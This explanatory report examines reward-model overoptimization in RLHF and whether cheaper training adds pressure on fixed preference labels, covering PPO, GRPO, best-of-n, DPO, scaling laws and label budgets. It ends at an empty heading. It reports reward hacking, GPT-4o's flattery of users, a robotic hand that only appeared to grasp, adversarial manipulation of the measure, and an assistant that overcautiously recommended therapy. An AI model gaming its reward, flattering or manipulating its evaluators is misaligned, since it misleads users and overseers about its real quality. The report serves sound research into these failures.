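# Does cheaper preference optimization mean more pressure against a fixed reward model?

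## What does it mean to press harder on a fixed reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers use this indirect method because, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nobody can write down a formula for what people want from a chatbot, but people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

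Suppose a team owns 100,000 of these judgements, or preference labels, and has already trained one model with them. Better software then halves the cost of training. The team can keep the savings, train for twice as long against the same reward model, train a bigger language model, or buy more labels. Only some of these choices press harder on the labels it already has, and pressing harder may or may not do damage. The figure of 100,000 is realistic for research. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the first study to measure the problem at length, generated that many comparisons, which a large model judged because human labels cost too much.

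### One prompt, from label to update

For example, the language model in training, known as the policy, writes two responses to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" Response A explains that air scatters blue light more than red. Response B claims that the sky reflects the sea. A labeller picks A, and "A over B, for this prompt" becomes one preference label. The label only ranks the two responses against each other. As Lambert points out, both responses can be wrong and a model can still learn from the comparison.

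The reward model turns such verdicts into scores. It is typically a language model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number. To train it, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, in which the probability that a labeller prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

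If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0, the formula yields a probability of 0.73 that the labeller picks A. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the labeller's choice. It is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B. Training adjusts the reward model until the average loss over the labels is low. A score of 2.0 means nothing by itself, because adding five points to every score would change none of the probabilities.

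From here on the labellers have no part in the process. The policy writes a fresh response, C, which no person has judged, and the reward model scores it at, say, 3.0. The update makes C more likely next time. Most developers also subtract a penalty for drift from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before this stage of training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual form of the penalized reward:

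r(C) − β × log(policy's probability of C / reference policy's probability of C)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the policy has become eight times as likely as the reference policy to write C, the penalty is 0.1 × log 8, or 0.21, which lowers C's score from 3 to 2.79. Developers use the penalty because the reward model was trained on responses like the reference policy's, and its scores are most reliable for such responses.

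A reward model is fixed if it gets no new labels while the policy trains against it. It becomes stale when the policy starts producing responses unlike those that people judged. Lambert therefore considers labels on responses from the current family of models the best kind to collect.

### Four methods and their use of the labels

Gao and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for reinforcement learning. The policy writes a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and another network, the value model, predicts the score. PPO makes responses that score above the prediction more likely and those that score below it less likely, while a clipping rule limits how much a single update gains from changing the probabilities, as Lambert describes. The labels affect the policy only through the reward model, which PPO can query as often as the budget allows.

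Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model and instead uses the average score of several responses to the same prompt as the baseline. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3, so the update favours the last response, disfavours the first two and leaves the third about where it was. Removing a network reduces memory use and computation, so GRPO is an example of the kind of reduction this report asks about. With a learned reward model, GRPO has the same relation to the labels as PPO. Developers also run GRPO on verifiable rewards, such as a unit test or a known answer, where there is no learned preference model to exploit. According to Lambert, the same training loop then needs different regularization, and KL penalties are less common.

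In best-of-n, the reference policy writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The policy isn't trained, so the developer presses harder on the reward model by raising n. The system has to generate and score n responses for every answer it gives, unless the developer trains a model to imitate the highest-scoring ones, as Meta did with Llama 2.

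Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the reward model as a separate object. Rafailov and colleagues begin from the penalized objective above, whose best solution mathematicians can write down: take the reference policy's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for r gives

r(response) = β × log(policy's probability / reference policy's probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

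The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, so the prompt term cancels. The resulting loss depends only on the policy, the reference policy, the constant β and the labels, with no separate reward model. Training raises the log ratio of A relative to that of B without sampling from the policy, so it takes much less compute than PPO.

For DPO, "fixed" therefore has to refer to the stored preference pairs rather than to a reward model. The policy's implicit reward is β times the log ratio of its probabilities to the reference model's, so it changes at every training step. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) notes that the training signal comes only from the two responses already in the dataset, whereas RLHF in its original form trains on samples from the current policy (*Explicit Preference Optimization*, 2025).

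DPO never searches for odd responses that happen to score well, but it can still learn to produce responses that nobody labelled. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. In it, a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset holds two conflicting labels, one for the first response over the second and one for the reverse. The loss is lowest when the policy splits evenly between those two, but it is equally low when the policy gives neither any weight and always writes the third, which no labeller saw. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so the labels leave much of the policy's behaviour unconstrained. Pressing harder in DPO means training more on the same pairs or using a smaller β, and in the paper's experiments enough of either lowered quality.

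### How far the policy has moved

KL divergence measures the drift. Draw responses from the policy, take for each the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose the reference policy writes A and B equally often, and after training the policy writes A nine times in ten. The divergence is

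0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

A policy that always wrote A would stand at log 2, or 0.69 nats, and could go no further in that direction.

For best-of-n, researchers use a formula in place of a measurement:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 10, the divergence is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats. At n = 1,000, it is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats, so a hundred times as many samples gives about four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000 and reached only about 10 nats.

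Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. The formula is nearly exact when n draws almost never repeat a response, which holds if n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below one. At n = 1,000, this condition requires every response to have a probability far below one in a million, which is plausible for a long essay but not for a yes-or-no question. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

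### Money, steps, divergence and reward

People who speak of "more optimization" may mean more money, more training steps, more KL divergence, or more proxy reward, which is the reward model's score. Working through an example shows that these don't always increase together.

The drift that comes from doubling the team's effort depends on how the team optimizes. If it uses best-of-n and goes from 1,000 samples to 2,000, the formula adds 0.69 nats, an increase of 12%. If it uses PPO with no KL penalty, doubling the steps implies about four times the divergence, because Gao and colleagues found that divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. With a KL penalty, the extra steps may add very little, because in the same experiments the penalty made the run settle early, much as if someone had stopped it. If the team spends its money on a bigger policy instead, the drift may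 even shrink, since their 6-billion-parameter policy had moved less than their 1.2-billion one after the same number of steps. These results come from one set of experiments with models from 2022 or earlier, and the square law cannot hold in all settings, but they are enough to show that drift does not rise with budget at any single rate.

KL divergence also has faults as a measure of optimization pressure. Reinforcement learning raises it far more than best-of-n does for a comparable gain, and Gao and colleagues conclude that it should not be used to compare methods. A change to the policy that is unrelated to the reward, such as a new spelling habit, raises the divergence without affecting the proxy reward or the true quality. A small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while raising the divergence only slightly.

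Proxy reward gained is closer to what the optimizer maximizes, and when Gao and colleagues plotted true quality against it, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. But proxy reward has no fixed scale. Two reward models trained on the same labels can give scores with different zeros and spreads, so the researchers recentred and rescaled theirs before comparing them. Win rate doesn't depend on the scale, but it saturates. Beirami and colleagues show that the best-of-n response beats a fresh response from the reference policy, as ranked by the reward model, at most n/(n + 1) of the time. That limit is 91% at n = 10 and 99.9% at n = 1,000. Going from 10 to 1,000 samples therefore adds little to the win rate, even though most of the divergence from the reference policy occurs in that range.

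Whether cheaper training means more pressure depends on how we define pressure. If pressure is money, a team that reinvests its saving in training applies no more than before, because it spends the same amount. If pressure is steps, the same team applies twice as much. Neither definition measures whether the policy has moved further from where it started. Most research uses KL divergence, within one method at a time. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) state the problem most clearly in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They seek the policy with the highest proxy reward whose divergence from the reference policy is at most K, where the proxy comes from M comparisons. K is the optimization pressure. In their notation, the team's saving matters if it leads to a larger K while M stays fixed.

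### Two gaps between the score and the goal

Pressure does harm only where the reward model's score differs from the goal. This may happen because the model mispredicts the labels people would give, or because those labels don't reflect what people want. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

To isolate the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They treated the large model's score for the final policy, the gold reward, as the true reward, and a smaller model's score as the proxy reward. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized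 policy earns higher proxy rewards even on new prompts, and the problem, according to Lambert, is the metric.

The labeller in that experiment is always right by construction, so the experiment does not cover mismatches between labels and what people actually want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They recall an early case in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned to look as though it were grasping a ball. A later case, which involved far more people, was an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users to an extreme degree. By Lambert's account, the offline benchmarks looked good and users in A/B tests preferred the new version, but expert testers said that it "felt off". The A/B preferences came directly from users, so they were not a reward model's error.

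The distinction affects what the team should buy. More labels of the same kind can bring the reward model closer to its labellers' judgments, but they won't correct a labeller's preference for flattery. The distinction also limits what a synthetic experiment can establish, because a policy may be safe when measured by the gold reward and already be getting worse for its users.

### What a "yes" needs

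For the team with 100,000 labels, cheaper training leads to a worse model through this route only if four claims all hold:

1. The team spends its saving on more optimization steps.
2. The extra steps carry the policy further from the reference policy.
3. The team does not renew its labels.
4. The drift passes the point at which true quality begins to fall.

More training steps, more policy drift and continued use of old labels together put more pressure on a fixed reward model. That pressure isn't necessarily harmful, because optimization improves a model before it damages it, and a team that used to stop too early would benefit from training longer. Any of the three conditions can also be absent. A team may spend the savings on a bigger model instead of more steps, a strong KL penalty may limit drift however many steps the team runs, and new labels, though expensive compared with computation,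 change the reward model itself.

The point at which further optimization becomes harmful also differs between methods. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this in a toy model small enough to compute exactly. The true reward started at 0.31. Selection among samples raised it to about 0.68, then drove it towards 0.10 as selection against the same proxy grew stronger. Adjusting the prompt within a limited range ended at 0.60, because those adjustments could not make the policy concentrate on the one output that the proxy most overrated. With another proxy, whose error the same limited adjustments could exploit, the method ended at a true reward of 0.04 and a proxy reward of 0.87.

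## What happens to true quality as optimization continues?

In most experiments, true quality rises at first, levels off, and then falls while the proxy reward keeps climbing. Later researchers compare their curves with those fitted in 2022 by Gao and colleagues, who used a large reward model to judge quality.

### The 2022 measurements

The judge came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. It compared two responses to a prompt and always marked the higher-scoring one as preferred, with no noise added. The researchers held back 10% of the 100,000 labels for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and a few used one with 6 billion. Both were GPT-3 models already trained on human-written demonstrations. Each run optimized the policy against one proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, while the judge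 scored the results. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in one set of experiments that varied its strength. On the gold scale, zero is the reference policy's average score and one unit is a standard deviation.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters and n = 10, the winning response was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. At n = 100, the winner was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. At n = 30,000, the winner was a description of a pothole, and the gold reward rose to 0.55. Gold reward is this erratic on single prompts, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many of them.

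### Two laws and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fitted the average gold reward:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast quality improves early on and β how fast the gain erodes. (This β is unrelated to the penalty strength in PPO or DPO.) Both depend on the reward model and its labels. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start, and the researchers picked it because the alternatives extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

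The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at

d = α/2β

and the gold reward there is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak lies at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

At that point α − β log d equals β, which makes the gold reward βd.

The exponential makes the reinforcement learning peak very sensitive to β. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, or 20 nats. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.3, the peak moves to d = 10.3, or 106 nats. In best-of-n, the same reduction in β increases the peak distance by only a third. A small error in estimating β therefore causes a large error in estimating how long a reinforcement learning run can safely continue.

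The formulas also give the price of missing the peak. The table shows how much of the peak gain is left at various distances.

| Distance d, as a multiple of the peak distance | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |
| 3 | −300% | −30% |

If a reinforcement learning run goes twice as far as the point where true quality peaks, the result is worse than at the peak but still better than with no training. In best-of-n, the gain vanishes at twice the peak distance, though hardly anyone could get that far. Doubling the distance quadruples the divergence, so if the peak is at n = 1,000, reaching that point takes about 50 billion samples.

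### What moves the peak

With larger reward models, true quality peaked later and higher. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A developer could therefore use more compute on the reward model to allow more optimization before true quality falls, without changing the policy or the labels.

More labels also helped, although Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much, and later work has tried to find one. Below about 2,000 labels, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. To check whether the small datasets did poorly only because they allowed too few training steps, the researchers compared new labels with repeated ones. A reward model that guesses at random has a validation loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 labels brought the loss to 0.686, four passes over the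 same 2,000 brought it to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different labels brought it to 0.655. The extra passes did not improve the gold reward either. Cheaper training would not have helped a team in that position, because its reward model had already learned what it could from the labels. The exact threshold is less certain because larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer labels to cross it, which contradicted other results inside OpenAI.

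Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion one because it started out better, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. This is surprising because a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's weak spots sooner. The comparison covers only two policy sizes, but it doesn't suggest that if a team spends its savings on a bigger policy, gold reward will peak at a lower KL divergence.

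The KL penalty made runs settle early but did not change the gold reward at any given divergence. It did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

### Why quality falls

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy to separate several ways this can happen, and two of them account for most of their curves.

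Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent random error, and both have an average of zero and a normal distribution. Among responses with proxy reward x, the average gold reward is

x × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

If gold reward and the proxy's error have equal variance, a response with a proxy reward of 2 has an expected gold reward of 1, and a response with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected gold reward of 2. On average, half of the gain in proxy reward comes from selecting responses with favorable errors, so gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward but keeps rising. This kind of noise can explain a gap between the two rewards but not a fall in gold reward.

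Extremal Goodhart arises when the policy leaves the region where people, or the judge, supplied labels. Suppose that among the labelled responses the longer one is nearly always better. The reward model learns that length is good, which is true within that region. Optimization then produces responses far longer than any in the dataset, and the reward model keeps rewarding length even where it adds nothing or makes the answer worse. OpenAI's researchers had seen policies do this in other experiments. Lambert mentions a cruder case, in which a policy repeats rare tokens that happen to raise the score. Here the relation between proxy and gold reward changes as the policy moves, so gold reward can go down. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the β term to extremal Goodhart and treat α as the part that noise affects. This interpretation of the curves is plausible, though none of their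 experiments separates the two effects.

The argument that noise cannot cause a fall in true quality depends on how the noise is distributed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed errors, where enormous errors occur more often than under a normal distribution. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no better than the reference policy, and a KL penalty does not rule them out. With light-tailed errors, a looser penalty lets the best policy become arbitrarily good. The researchers measured the tails of some reward models and found that they looked light, so extremal Goodhart is the more likely cause of a fall for models of that kind.

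Manheim and Garrabrant also describe adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues considered their own models too weak to do this and cautioned that their scaling laws may not hold for models that can.

True quality need not fall as optimization continues. If a proxy overrates every response by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that best-of-n under such a proxy cannot do systematic harm. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four ways the true reward can change: it can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start. They also state a theorem that the true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point, whatever the true reward is.

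As stated, the theorem is too strong. Suppose true quality is 1 for responses between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles of proxy reward and for those above the 99.999th, and 0 for all others. Average quality under best-of-n is then 0.10 at n = 1, 0.91 at n = 100, 0.10 at n = 10,000 and 1.00 at n = 1,000,000. The conclusion holds if true quality changes direction only once as the proxy reward rises, which is a reasonable guess for many reward models but has to be checked. A developer who has seen quality fall over the range of n it can run can't be certain how quality changes at larger n.

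### The same curve in DPO

Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different losses to the same log ratios. IPO aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and the rejected response, and SLiC stops widening the margin once it is large enough. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts at seven settings of the penalty strength, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew.

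With a loose penalty, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies performed best after training on a quarter of the dataset, then got worse over the rest of the first pass. A developer who habitually runs one full pass may therefore already be training past the peak, even if savings on compute haven't prompted any extra training.

Model size mattered much more than in the 2022 experiments. The smallest policy deteriorated almost at once, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. This is probably because the policy in DPO-type methods is also the implicit reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models moved the peak in true quality. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the curve, but quality still rose and then fell.

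The reinforcement learning law fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law, so these data confirm a peak but are not enough to distinguish between the two laws. For models of a given size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had any clear relation to the win rate, so monitoring these usual training statistics would not have revealed the peak.

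### Gaps and plateaus

Anthropic had looked for overoptimization slightly earlier, using human labels. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then optimized policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the held-out one. Larger reward models withstood more optimization, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly on the largest, which had 52 billion parameters.

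This design needs no artificial judge, but it probably understates the problem. Both halves came from the same labellers and largely the same models, so the two reward models can share a flaw, and a policy that exploits it will score well on both. The gap between the scores can also widen while the held-out score is still rising.

The same researchers saw a clearer failure in an early version of their assistant. Many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The reward model's harmlessness scores had reached the extreme upper end of the labelled data, while its helpfulness scores were still well within the normal range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness. A single run can therefore be past the peak on one kind of prompt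 and short of it on another, and an average over all prompts would not show this.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found a plateau in larger models. The study trained more than 20 models from the GLM family, with 9, 32 and about 200 billion parameters, on mathematics, code and general chat. When PPO training used more than 200,000 prompts, the reward rose steadily to the end, but scores on benchmarks such as MATH and LiveCodeBench rose quickly at first and then barely moved. Increasing the number of responses sampled per prompt from one to four helped most. Sixteen added little, and made the result markedly worse on AlignBench, a test of general chat quality. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks was 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy and 1.9% for the 200-billion one. OpenAI's larger policy had also shown a smaller gain.

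If quality plateaus, a team with spare compute that keeps optimizing will waste compute more than it will damage the model. Two details make that conclusion less certain. The reward model of Hou and colleagues had also learned from answers marked right or wrong, and most of their benchmarks measure correctness, so the proxy was closer to the goal than it is in ordinary chat. And GRPO, the cheaper algorithm, ended with about the same scores as PPO but tended to move the policy much further from the reference policy and to make responses longer. That drift did not visibly lower scores on benchmarks with definite answers. AlignBench, where quality depends on preferences, left less room for error, and training with the smaller reward model even gave better results there than training with the larger one.

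Adding prompts does not solve the problem by itself. *Does RLHF Scale?* found only marginal gains from more prompts, and *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a noticeable loss of performance when the share of newly collected training prompts rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, which it attributes to a scarcity of good prompts. Whatever the cause, adding prompts without labels gives the reward model more of the policy's outputs to score but no new data to improve it.

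### Tests on current models

GPT-3 and Pythia are old models, and a better-trained reward model might withstand optimization indefinitely. Of three relevant studies from 2026, two tracked quality past its peak, and both found that it declined.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) uses Qwen3 models for creative writing. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes on stories, labelled about 22,000 pairs of stories to train smaller reward models. These reward models are generative, so they write a verdict, A or B, instead of giving a score, and some reason before giving it. For each prompt, the policy wrote two new stories, a fixed reward model picked the better one, and a DPO update followed.

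With a 4-billion-parameter policy and a reasoning reward model of the same size, the judge's rating of the policy peaked at 803 Elo and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, this gap means the judge would prefer the peak version over the later one about 85% of the time. By then, a policy trained against an off-the-shelf reward model that had seen none of the labels was ahead at 542. The fresh stories did not prevent the decline because the reward model never got new labels for them.

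Raychev and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy poorly predicts how much optimization pressure it can withstand. Reward models that reasoned before answering agreed with the judge more often on a fixed test set, but those that answered immediately produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. In the 4-billion-parameter case, the peak was 961 without reasoning and 803 with it. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust. That may hold among reward models trained the same way, but it evidently does not hold across training methods.

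True quality can also fall when a policy is optimized against a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a grader checks one by one. Rubrics are more explicit than learned preference scores, but optimization can still exploit their gaps. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions and tested on a different, harder set improved on both proxy and gold measures until about step 240. The gold score peaked there at 31.2% and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score continued rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

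Aouad and colleagues came closest to repeating the 2022 set-up, with a 70-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and best-of-n up to 8,192 samples, or about 8 nats. They tuned n for each reward model and analysed the highest gold reward it reached. Their main results therefore show how high gold reward peaks and how that peak rises with the number of labels, but provide little information about the decline that follows.

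None of the three papers tested a frontier-sized policy. In the older results where quality held up, such as those for the largest IPO model and the GLM benchmarks, optimization had either changed the policy less or used a reward closer to verifiable correctness.

### Can a model stand in for people?

Nearly all of these curves measure a policy's quality with scores from a judge model rather than human ratings. The usual defence is that the judge is much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a study of repeated labelling, justifies a 7-billion-parameter judge this way when the proxies have 70 or 160 million parameters. A larger judge is harder to imitate, but substituting it for human raters can still distort the result in either direction.

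Using a reward model to judge true quality may understate the problem. Reward models resemble one another in architecture and training, so a proxy can learn to match a model judge more easily than it can learn people's preferences. The 2022 labels also had no noise, whereas people disagree with each other and with themselves. And if a policy exploits an error that the proxy and the judge share, the gold reward goes up even though true quality doesn't.

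It may also make the problem look too large, or at least put the peak in the wrong place. The judge is a trained model too, and the policy drifts away from the judge's training data as well as the proxy's. Raychev and colleagues say that their judge's 79% agreement with Reddit votes on human-written stories does not show that it is reliable on what the policy writes later. When they used a different model as judge, the comparison between the two kinds of reward model was inconclusive overall. The 2022 judge also made mistakes, such as preferring the pothole to the sponge.

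The best evidence comes from tests that don't rely on a model as the final judge. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) checks responses against the answer key to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The accuracy of ordinary best-of-n first rises and then falls as the number of samples increases. The answer key is fixed, so a judge's quirks can't explain the decline. In part of Anthropic's study, crowdworkers compared versions of the assistant from different points in training. They found that the assistant improved considerably, but its ratings did not match the reward model's predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the mismatch to the shift in the policy's responses, even though that reward model received fresh labels about once a week.

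The gap between score and quality appears with human judges, and quality does fall when measured against an answer key. But neither test gives a value for α or β, and a peak at 20 nats under one model judge is not evidence that human ratings would peak there too.

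## How much optimization can a set of labels support?

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues gave a formula, missing from the 2022 experiments, for how the achievable gold reward depends on the number of labels. In their model, the maximum gain from optimization grows with the square root of the KL divergence, up to a limit set by the number of labels. That limit grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels, so each extra nat of useful KL divergence takes about 2.7 times as many labels.

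### A model of choosing from a list

In this model, writing a response means picking one from a huge fixed list. The gold reward of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, and the policy has to pick a relevant one. Before the prompt arrives, labellers compare M pairs of responses from the list, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt.

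The reference policy picks without regard to reward, so its average gold reward is μ. The trained policy can use the labels, but its KL divergence from the reference policy must not exceed K. Its gain is its average gold reward minus μ.

Because the rewards are independent, comparing two responses gives no information about a third. But real reward models generalize, so one that has learned to prefer a correct explanation of why the sky is blue will probably also prefer a correct explanation of why sunsets are red. Here, a single parameter, p, represents all generalization of this kind. If p is large, labels on responses to one prompt are often useful for another.

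Aouad and colleagues prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The bound holds for error-free labels and for noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. It also holds for every method of turning labels into a policy, so a better-designed reward model cannot beat it under the same assumptions.

### Why the gain has two limits

Suppose first that the policy knew every gold reward exactly. Drift would still limit its gain, because very good responses are rare under the reference policy. Let X be the gold reward of the chosen response minus μ. Under the reference policy X has a normal distribution, so for any positive number t the average of exp(tX) is at most exp(t²σ²/2). A standard inequality from information theory limits how far an average can move when the distribution changes. The average of a quantity f under the new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm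 of the average of exp(f) under the old one. With f = tX this becomes

t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the right-hand side as small as possible, leaves

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

By the same arithmetic, moving the mean of a normal distribution up by z standard deviations requires a KL divergence of z²/2 nats, so a gain of three standard deviations requires 4.5 nats and a gain of four requires 8. This accounts for the square-root rise at the start of the 2022 curves.

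The other half of the proof uses the number of labels instead of drift. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them are relevant to the prompt. If nobody compared a response, the best estimate of its reward is μ, so picking it gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore gain at most what it would by always picking the best relevant response that labellers saw.

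Let Z be the amount by which that best response exceeds μ, or zero if none does. Then exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(tX) over all the relevant labelled responses, and its average is at most

1 + 2pM × exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2)

The exponential function curves upward, so exp(t × average of Z) is no larger than the average of exp(tZ). Taking logarithms gives

t × gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2

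This is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same choice of t finishes the proof. Both limits hold, so the bound is the smaller of the two.

This second half assumes that the exact reward of every response in the dataset is available, whereas a response that appears in one comparison has only won or lost once. To show that labels can deliver gains of this order, Aouad and colleagues take √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which ranks them completely. The guaranteed gain then has the same form, with a smaller constant and with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). For a fixed p, as M and K become very large, the guarantee and the ceiling come within a factor of √2 of each other.

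At realistic sizes they can be much further apart. With 100,000 comparisons, this construction ranks only 447 responses. If p is 0.001, none of them is relevant to a typical prompt. The guarantee requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, so at that value of p it needs at least 8 million labels. Part of the shortfall comes from choosing all pairs in advance. A sorting procedure that picks each comparison based on earlier results could rank several thousand responses with the same 100,000 error-free labels, but the model does not allow for that, and the researchers leave it to future work.

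### From labels to a divergence budget

If K is below log(1 + 2pM), the labels could support more drift. Once K is above that value, only more labels can raise the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting K grow like log(pM).

If p is 0.001 for the team with 100,000 labels, then 2pM is 200 and the budget is log 201, or 5.3 nats. Best-of-n reaches that divergence at n = 545, and the ceiling on the gain is 3.26 standard deviations of gold reward. Doubling the labels raises the budget by 0.7 nats to 6.0, the matching n to 1,089, and the ceiling by 6% to 3.46 standard deviations.

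These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured p and it is unclear how to measure it for a real reward model. The table shows how much the results depend on p.

| p | Budget with 100,000 labels | Matching n | Budget with 200,000 labels | Matching n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3.0 nats | 56 | 3.7 nats | 110 |
| 0.001 | 5.3 nats | 545 | 6.0 nats | 1,089 |
| 0.01 | 7.6 nats | 5,438 | 8.3 nats | 10,875 |

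A tenfold error in p produces a tenfold error in n, so this formula is not a reliable way to choose a sample count. The relationship between labels and n is more reliable. In every row, doubling the labels almost exactly doubles n. If sampling costs half as much and a team responds by drawing twice as many samples, it needs about twice as many labels to stay in the same position relative to the ceiling.

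For reinforcement learning, the number of labels needed can grow far faster. Under the square law from 2022, doubling the steps of a PPO run without a KL penalty would raise its divergence from 5.3 nats to about 21. With p at 0.001, supporting 21 nats requires roughly 800 billion labels. That number overstates the need, because reinforcement learning uses up much of its divergence on changes that barely affect the reward. Still, the divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, while the divergence that labels can support grows with the logarithm of their number, so the first will soon exceed the second.

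### Testing the formula

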